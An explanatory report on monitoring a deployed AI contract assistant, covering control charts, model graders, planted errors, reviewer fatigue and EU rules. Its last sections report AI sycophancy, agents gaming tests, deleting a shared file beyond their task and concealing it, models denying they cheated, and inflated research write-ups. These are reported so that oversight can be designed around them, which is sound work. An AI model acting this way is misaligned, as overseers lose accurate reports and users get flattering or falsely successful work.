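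The office will sometimes need a new baseline. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, a chart designed to detect a rise from 2% to 4% won't show the rate climbing back to 2%. Someone should set the new baseline deliberately and record the reason, and the office should keep the original for comparison. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable adjustments can hide a large decline in quality.

### Worse answers or harder contracts

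When the chart raises an alarm, the office must find out whether the assistant got worse or the contracts got harder. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to monitor medical AI by separately tracking the inputs, the outcomes to be predicted, and the relationship between them. Auditors can sort the contracts into ordinary and unusual ones and calculate an error rate for each type. The table compares the earlier example, in which a new client brings more unusual contracts, with a real decline in the assistant.

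| | At the start | Harder contracts | Worse assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts that are unusual | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate on ordinary contracts | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate on unusual contracts | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Overall error rate | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Error rate at the original mix | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The last row applies the new error rates to the old mix of contracts. If the overall rate in that row stays at 2%, the contracts have changed. Whatever the cause, the office acts on 40 bad summaries a week, so it still needs to respond, perhaps by having staff read the unusual contracts themselves.

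The CUSUM can make the same adjustment as it goes. In 2000, Stefan Steiner and colleagues published a version for surgery that allows for each patient's risk, so that a surgeon doesn't trigger an alarm just by taking on sicker patients. For the office, a correct summary of an unusual contract would subtract ln(0.89/0.78) = 0.132, and a correct summary of an ordinary one only 0.010. An error on either type would add 0.693, because the chart is looking for a doubled error rate in both. A larger share of unusual contracts would bring more errors but also more of the larger subtractions, so the total would not tend to rise.

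As with fixed tests, concentrating on unusual contracts speeds up detection if the assistant has got worse on them. A rise from 11% to 22% takes about 60 audits to detect, or less than three weeks at 25 a week.

Sorting contracts into categories doesn't help if the categories miss what makes a contract hard to summarize. For example, ordinary supply agreements might be getting longer. If the provider still offers the earlier model version, the office can run the newly audited contracts through it. Auditors have already written down the key terms, so scoring a second set of summaries takes little work. If the old version now also makes errors in 4% of the summaries, harder contracts are the more likely explanation.

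### Using a model to grade every summary

The office could also give each contract and its summary to a second AI model and ask it to flag errors. This model grader could check all 1,000 summaries a week, but it would miss some errors and flag some correct summaries.

Its sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 97%. At a true error rate *e*, the share of summaries it flags is:

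flagged share = sensitivity × *e* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

*e* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 6% of summaries, the estimated error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders.

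Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and human votes as the truth. The uncorrected scores were noticeably biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

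When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. With 6% flagged, a specificity of 98% implies an error rate of 5.1%, and a specificity of 96% implies 2.6%. Checking 200 good summaries by hand gives the specificity a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the office couldn't tell 96% from 98%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero.

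It may therefore be better to use the human checks to audit the summaries directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of human checks. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to beat human checks alone on Chatbot Arena, though one was on an easier benchmark. By their variance formula, using the office's grader would take about 2.7 times as many human checks as direct audits to measure a 2% error rate with the same precision.

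A grader is much more useful for detecting a change than for measuring the error rate. When the true rate rises from 2% to 4%, the flagged share rises from 4.5% to 6.1%, or from about 45 summaries a week to 61. Detecting that rise takes about 1,250 graded summaries, slightly more than a week's worth, or 390 human audits, which take eight weeks at 50 a week. If the grader behaves the same throughout, errors in its estimated specificity largely cancel out when the office compares two periods. It is probably best to chart the grader's flags as an early warning, and use random human audits to confirm any alarm and measure the true rate.

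Results from earlier human checks can still be useful after quality falls. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of errors changes, as long as the grader treats good and bad outputs as it did before. Several other correction methods become biased when that share changes. But even an unchanged grader can treat a new kind of error differently from the old ones.

### Errors that the grader shares with the assistant

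A grader is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. Graders marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so an update that improved the assistant could look like a decline.

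Suppose an update doubles the contract assistant's error rate and the grader misses all the new errors. The grader will still flag about 4.5% of summaries, as before. The grader can also miss errors caused by software it shares with the assistant. If a program drops the annexes before passing contracts to both, neither can detect that a clause is missing. The grader should therefore process the original scans with separate software, and preferably run on another company's model.

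Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap among nine graders. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent graders. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

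A second grader may not catch the first one's errors, even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model built for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these may not be true errors, since human raters also disagreed or followed unwritten conventions. The overlap could also come from similar training or overly literal reading, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations. Still, they suggest that agreement between two graders is weak evidence that a summary is correct.

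Graders can drift too, since most offices would rent one from a provider that might update it without notice. If the grader's specificity fell from 97% to 95.5% while the assistant stayed the same, the flagged share would rise from 4.5% to 6%, just as it would if the assistant's error rate had doubled. To detect this, the office can have the grader mark the same few hundred old summaries every week. If its verdicts change by more than the usual variation, the grader has changed.

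The office also has to keep auditing a random sample of new summaries by hand, including those the grader passed. If auditors look only at flagged summaries, they will learn how many flags are false but not how many errors the grader misses. The grader's sensitivity, the share of bad summaries it flags, is especially hard to measure from a random sample, because 400 audits at a 2% error rate would include only about eight bad summaries. The office can add known bad summaries from the months when staff checked everything, but the errors in those may differ from the ones the assistant makes now.

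### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Hospitals have the most experience monitoring AI in use. Even so, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no way to detect drift continuously.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a radiology team at the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week, for example to outline organs on scans. Automatic alerts report crashes every day. Each week, the team examines control charts of how often the algorithms run and how staff use the results, and once a year it reviews each algorithm in detail. For counts such as weekly runs, the team sets the control limits using data from before the current calendar year, so a slow change within the year can't shift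 them.

The charts and a weekly email showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to certain MRI scans, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a technical change had broken the connection, and the team retired the algorithm because an alternative was already in use. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned from radiologists that results were missing.

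A slower problem affected an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its monthly rate of technical failures rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists reported individual failures, but each one looked different. Only the annual review revealed that new scanners were causing the failures, because they often produced images too large for the algorithm. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to start from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending it the largest images and developed a new model.

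These results show that control charts can reveal faults before users complain, and that a running average can make a steady rise look harmless. They provide less evidence about accuracy, because the programme mainly tracks use and technical failures. It relies on staff to report outputs that are complete but wrong, although for three algorithms the team can also compare the output with a person's corrected version. Cook and colleagues don't describe random accuracy audits. If staff had stopped looking closely, their charts would probably not reveal a rise from 2% to 4% in plausible but wrong results.

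An alarm is also of little use if nobody has to respond to it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care. Each monitoring plan in the framework specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. For the contract office, the plan might name one manager who, after an alarm, orders 200 extra audits and has staff read all high-value contracts until the results are in.

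### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires monitoring only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or built into medical devices. An ordinary contract assistant probably isn't one of them.

The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems, called deployers, must monitor them, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The wording quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* requires deployers to base their monitoring on the provider's instructions for use, so they may have little to do if those instructions don't mention audits. Neither duty specifies random samples, control charts or a deadline for detecting a decline.

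The European Union postponed these rules in July 2026. Deployers' duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The providers' duty applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms in its updated timeline. But the rules that define high-risk systems start on the later dates, so the duty should have little effect before then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

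Systems on the market before the later dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If public authorities are meant to use them, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

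## Planted errors and other ways to keep human review effective

Random audits measure how often the assistant is wrong, but not how many of its errors the staff would catch. To measure that, the contract office can plant errors. It takes a correct summary, changes the notice period or deletes the paragraph on liability, and puts it among the week's other work. Because the office knows where each planted error is, it can count how many the staff find.

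### Estimating the errors that staff miss

Suppose the office suspects a decline and has staff check all 1,000 summaries in one week, with 40 planted errors among them. They catch 24 of the 40, a catch rate of about 60%, and also find 18 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then:

real errors present = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors caught = 18 × 40 / 24 = 30

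The reviewers have therefore probably missed about 12 real errors. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed the same calculation in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 45% to 74%, so the true number of errors, estimated at 30, could be anywhere from 24 to 40. Chance also affects the 18 errors found, since reviewers who catch 60% of errors won't find exactly 18 out of 30 every time. Allowing for that widens the range to roughly 20 to 44, which is an error rate of 2.0% to 4.4%. One week of planted errors is therefore not enough to determine whether the assistant's error rate has doubled.

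Planted errors are much better at showing that checking has collapsed than at estimating the number of real errors. In the earlier example, the error log shrank even though real errors doubled, because staff had cut their checking from half the summaries to one in ten. With 40 planted errors a week, the same staff would have caught about 16 at first and about 3 later, and no manager could have mistaken that drop for an improvement in the assistant. The estimate of real errors would still have been imprecise. If staff find 3 real errors and 3 of 40 planted ones, the best estimate is 40 real errors, but the range is roughly 15 to 115.

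This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to see. Suppose half the 40 planted errors are wrong terms and half are missing clauses, and staff catch 16 of the wrong terms but only 8 of the missing clauses. If the 18 real errors they found are 8 wrong terms and 10 missing clauses, the estimate rises from 30 to 8 / 0.8 + 10 / 0.4 = 35. If the office had planted only wrong terms, it would have used a catch rate of 80% for everything and estimated about 23.

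The office can draw realistic errors from its archive of the months when staff checked everything. These are probably easier to spot than average, because the archive contains only errors that somebody caught. Errors that auditors found in summaries the staff had already approved would make a harder and more useful set.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag while a security screener inspects it. The idea dates from about 1990, but computers fast enough for it had only recently become available when *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Orrd, 2000) reported on its introduction in the United States.

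The best evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, equivalent to a rise from a 79% chance to about 85%.

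The scores are a less reliable measure of how many real threats a screener would find. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the planted images, probably because some of those images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

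*Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later study, found a smaller problem. About one planted image in six had visible flaws, and these had little effect on detection compared with other factors. In the UK, a contractor reviews new images for quality before airports use them, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The contract office could similarly ask a lawyer who didn't write the planted errors to try to tell them from real ones.

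It is less clear that planted images make screeners better at finding real weapons. Airports use them partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, and partly because screeners rarely get feedback on real threats. Laboratory experiments on similar monitoring tasks suggest that planted signals help, at least when they closely resemble real ones and people get immediate feedback. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a larger share of planted images over the four years. But they may just have learned to recognize the images, since the airport used libraries of about 1,000 and was replacing as little as 10% a year. The study also had no comparison group working without planted images.

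The software also planted items rarely, in only 2.9% of bags, though this is far more often than real bombs appear. In the luggage experiments described earlier, people missed almost half the weapons when 2% of bags contained one.

The airport data also show that a few planted errors reveal little about one person's performance. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener to get a first indication of who was better and who was worse. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 images on average. An office that planted 40 errors a week among twenty employees would need 50 weeks to give each of them 100. Within a week or two, it can learn how well the staff as a whole are checking, but it shouldn't rank individual employees.

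### Training people with deliberate failures

Planted errors can also be part of training. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. During training, one group saw the aid give some wrong diagnoses, while the other group only heard that it could be wrong.

The people who had seen failures later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice, though not all of it. But the training did not clearly reduce the number who followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Those who followed it had generally checked less than the others, so more checking ought to help. An experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. In the larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had seen an early failure were much less likely to follow wrong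 advice at the end.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the effect survives months of good work. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to lose their caution after a single correct task, although there were very few of them. If caution fades that quickly, an office would do better to spread planted errors through the year than to put them all into one training day.

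### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the assistant's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, one that made them wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants rated the most helpful designs worst, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

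People who answer before seeing advice can still change a correct answer afterwards. In the art and dermatology studies that Liu reanalysed, everyone answered alone first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. But the first answer leaves a record, so an office could see how often its staff abandon a correct reading of a contract.

The extra work is a bigger obstacle for contract summaries, because someone who has to write the whole summary first gains nothing from having an assistant. The software could instead ask only about the most important terms. It could open the contract, ask the employee to enter the notice period and the liability cap, and only then display the summary. This would also catch a missing liability clause, which an employee who starts from the summary may never think to look for.

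### Asking people less often

Many systems ask for human approval so often that people stop reading the requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that asking less often can be safer. In the simulation, an AI coding agent proposes 125 actions, and a filter gives each one a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

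The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%. The table shows the results for three values of *C*.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
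|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the curve to real behaviour. The actions were also unusually risky. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas only a few in every 100 contract summaries are bad.

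The advantage of asking less often also depends on which requests the filter removes. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so skipping requests at random would reduce the number caught. Skipping helps when the filter removes mostly safe actions, because the dangerous ones then reach the reviewer earlier. The contract office can't reliably tell which summaries are wrong, but it does know which contracts are valuable. It could ask staff to check those and leave the others to random audits.

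Companies are already reducing the number of approval requests that users receive. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, describes a small AI model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and usually gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try something safer without involving the user. About 7% of conversations lead to an interruption. These figures show that users get fewer requests, but not that they read the remaining ones more carefully or that the system catches more errors.

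If reviewers had fewer approval requests to read, they would have time for better ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an AI agent. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attached file from the raw invoices. A conventional request described only the last step, sending a file to an approved person.

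With conventional requests, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. This rate fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, and to 24.2% when the display linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate actions fell much less, from 91.7% with conventional requests to 85.8% with the linked display, so people weren't simply refusing everything.

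The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the linked display and 16.3 seconds with the conventional one. At those speeds, a reviewer could handle about 36 requests in twenty minutes with the linked display, or 74 with the conventional one. The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last, because each person made only 12 decisions and half the actions were unsafe.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped checking

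Managers could also check review records for signs of inattention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they take longer over complicated work, and how often they disagree with the AI or ask for more information. If a reviewer misses planted errors, the organisation could give that person a break, different work or more training.

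Mitchell and colleagues argue that measures such as breaks, rotation and planted errors have an advantage because they don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. But theirs is a position paper and doesn't test the proposals. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more AI-written code over time, but they didn't test their suggested remedies either. The table lists the main proposals from both papers and the closest evidence for each.

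| Proposal | What the contract office would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signals | Record how long staff keep each contract open | No test in either paper |
| Disagreement signals | Track how often staff correct a summary | No test in either paper |
| Rotation | Move staff regularly between checking and other work | Airport data on tiredness within a shift, but not on habits over months |
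| Streak audits | Have a second person recheck long runs of approvals | No test in either paper |
| Personal dashboards | Show staff their approval rates beside errors found later | No test in either paper |
| Unaided practice | Have staff summarise some contracts themselves | Some evidence of lost skill, but no test of this remedy |

Review times and correction rates can be misleading signs of how carefully people check. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided faster with the linked display than with the full log but didn't approve more unsafe actions. A long review time may only mean that an employee left a contract open during lunch. Staff will also correct fewer summaries if the assistant improves, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less checking.

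The main argument for rotating reviewers is short-term fatigue. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, slightly at first and then increasingly. Yu and colleagues instead want rotation to stop any one person from reviewing too large a share of an agent's work and getting used to approving it. Rotation may not help much with that, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted an AI adviser from the first conversation, so a new reviewer won't necessarily be sceptical. Rotation can also take a contract away from the employee who negotiated it and is most likely to spot a wrong term.

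Long runs of approvals are normal when most of the work is good. At an error rate of 2%, an employee who checks every summary and catches 80% of the errors has a 45% chance of approving 50 in a row. That chance doesn't fall to 5% until the run reaches about 186. Rechecking all 186 summaries at half an hour each would take 93 hours and find about four errors if the employee had checked nothing, or about one if the employee had checked carefully.

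Planted errors can show sooner whether someone has stopped checking. A careful checker who catches 80% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing three planted ones in a row, if those are no harder to catch than real errors. An office that sees a suspiciously long run of approvals from one employee could therefore plant a few errors in that person's next batch before paying for a full recheck. Three misses would be a good reason to talk to the employee, but so few planted errors can't show whether someone who does check is slightly better or worse than a colleague.

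### Keeping planted errors fair and contained

Planted errors take up time that staff could spend on real ones. At the earlier price of $2 for a quick check, 40 extra summaries would cost $80 a week. The office can avoid part of that cost by altering summaries that staff were going to check anyway. It should also stop or reduce the planting once it knows how well staff catch errors. If staff catch none of the first 40, the office will learn little from planting another 40 the next week, and the money would be better spent on audits.

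Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing code. The dispute began when researchers there, without asking first, sent the maintainers deliberately flawed changes to test their reviews. Airports at least avoid the secrecy. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images measured their performance.

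But openness doesn't remove the fear of punishment. European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may aim for good scores instead of good work. Screeners could learn to look for badly inserted images, and office staff could learn which kinds of mistake their office usually plants. Reporting only the office's overall catch rate would reduce both problems.

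The most serious risk is that a planted error ends up in real work. In January 2010, Slovak police hid real explosives in airline passengers' luggage to test sniffer dogs, and one package flew to Dublin because an officer failed to remove it. Threat image projection avoids this danger by changing only the picture on the screen. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger explain that screeners get a message when they find a planted image, and another if they miss one for too long. After finding one, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the planted image, because the bag might also contain a real threat.

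It also matters who can use the software that plants the errors. In a US government audit, Stefani (1999) reported that the aviation agency had agreed to issue procedures for planting images and to control use of the software.

The office could copy most of these safeguards. A few named people would plant the errors, and the software would keep the correct version of each summary. When an employee approved or corrected a planted summary, the software would restore the correct version, describe the error and prompt the employee to check the summary again. It would also block planted summaries from being sent out and list any still in circulation at the end of the day.

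These protections work only if nobody uses a summary before approving it. If an employee reads a false termination date and immediately phones the client, the software can't undo the call. Where people work that way, it is safer to plant errors in copies of completed contracts, even though staff may recognise them. The software should also keep planted summaries out of the library that the assistant searches, or the assistant may copy the false terms into its later work.

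## Misbehaviour that users are unlikely to report

More checking normally reveals more of an assistant's errors, because users object to those they find, but some misbehaviour gets past even careful users. An assistant may tell people what they want to hear, so they approve of an answer even after reading every word. It may also cut corners in work that people rarely examine, in which case even a high verification rate is a misleading measure of quality.

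Suppose the contract office's staff check 900 of the week's 1,000 summaries and catch every error in them, but always skip the 100 longest contracts. If 2% of the summaries are bad and the errors are spread evenly, staff find 18 of the 20 bad summaries. The assistant then starts reading only the first part of long contracts, which adds 20 bad summaries a week, all among the 100 that nobody checks. Staff still find 18 errors in 900 checks, or 2%, although the true rate has doubled to 4%. This can happen without the assistant knowing which contracts staff skip, because long contracts take more work and both may do less than they should on them.

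### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in training, where OpenAI has a model write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

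The update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

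A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because if people prefer flattering answers, a bigger sample only measures that preference more precisely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted those models more than less sycophantic ones.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

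So users' reactions did help to expose the fault quickly. The episode shows that users can give favourable ratings to a seriously faulty update, but not that they will tolerate flattery indefinitely. This was a large, sudden change in a product that 500 million people used every week. A milder change spread over several months might not have provoked the same reaction. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how strongly users favoured the update.

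OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret taking flattering advice, but it won't help when they never find out that the advice was bad.

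In the contract office, a manager keen to close a deal might rate a summary highly because it calls an unlimited liability clause "normal for this kind of agreement". An audit that only compares facts might also pass the summary, since it does mention the clause. The office could test for this by submitting the same contract twice, once with a message saying that the manager hopes to sign and once with a message expressing doubts. The two summaries should agree on what the risks are and how serious each one is.

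### How often agents cheat in tests

An agent can also please its user by making unfinished or improper work look successful. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows the scores of seven of the 20 models.

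| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Whoever set the task would have seen the free space and had no reason to complain.

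Each model's score is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so an assistant that cheats in 4% of them won't necessarily cheat on 4% of everyday work. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

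An assistant may therefore cheat more or less often after its provider switches models without telling users. Going from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have cut the cheating rate from 14.1% to 4.1% in these scenarios. Moving customers to a cheaper model could raise the rate just as much, and the finished work might look no different.

METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warns that prompt wording can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI's newer models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test five months later, but the two organisations used different tasks, so the results don't show how much OpenAI's models had improved.

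Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Reports that leave out the bad news

An agent can mislead its user without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

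Both models reported better results than their methods justified because they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

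The write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on, and described the new methods in detail even though those methods did little. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The experiment covered only one research problem, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results. It does show that the final report could have misled a reader, and that reading the full record would have revealed the problem.

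A contract summary can mislead by covering the main agreement thoroughly without mentioning that the annexes failed to load. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files.

Agents have also concealed their actions outside tests, in real use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. The catalogue can't show how common this is, and it leaves out every case that an agent concealed successfully.

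### What random selection guarantees

A random audit doesn't require a list of all the places where an assistant might cut corners, which nobody could write in advance. If every output has the same chance of selection, a bad one from the longest contract is as likely to be sampled as a bad one from the shortest, as long as the office draws the sample after the assistant has finished.

With an audit rate *a*, a catch rate *s* and *n* bad outputs, the chance that auditors recognise at least one is:

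1 − (1 − *a* × *s*)ⁿ

If auditors recognise every bad output in their sample, a random 5% audit has a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 bad outputs and a 95% chance of finding at least one of 60, wherever they occur. In the example with long contracts, staff checked 90% of the work and had no chance of finding the 20 new bad summaries. A random 5% audit would probably have found at least one in the first week.

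The table shows how the chance of detection falls when auditors overlook some of the bad outputs in their sample.

| Sampled bad outputs that auditors recognise | Chance of finding at least one of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% |

If a fault produces 20 bad outputs a week, auditors who recognise every bad output they review need about three weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they recognise only one in ten, they need about 30 weeks.

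Auditors may rarely catch this kind of misbehaviour. If the assistant didn't open an annex but guessed its contents correctly, the summary will match the contract, and an auditor who compares the two will pass it. Auditors therefore also need the log of pages the assistant opened, and should check that the summary mentions any pages the assistant skipped.

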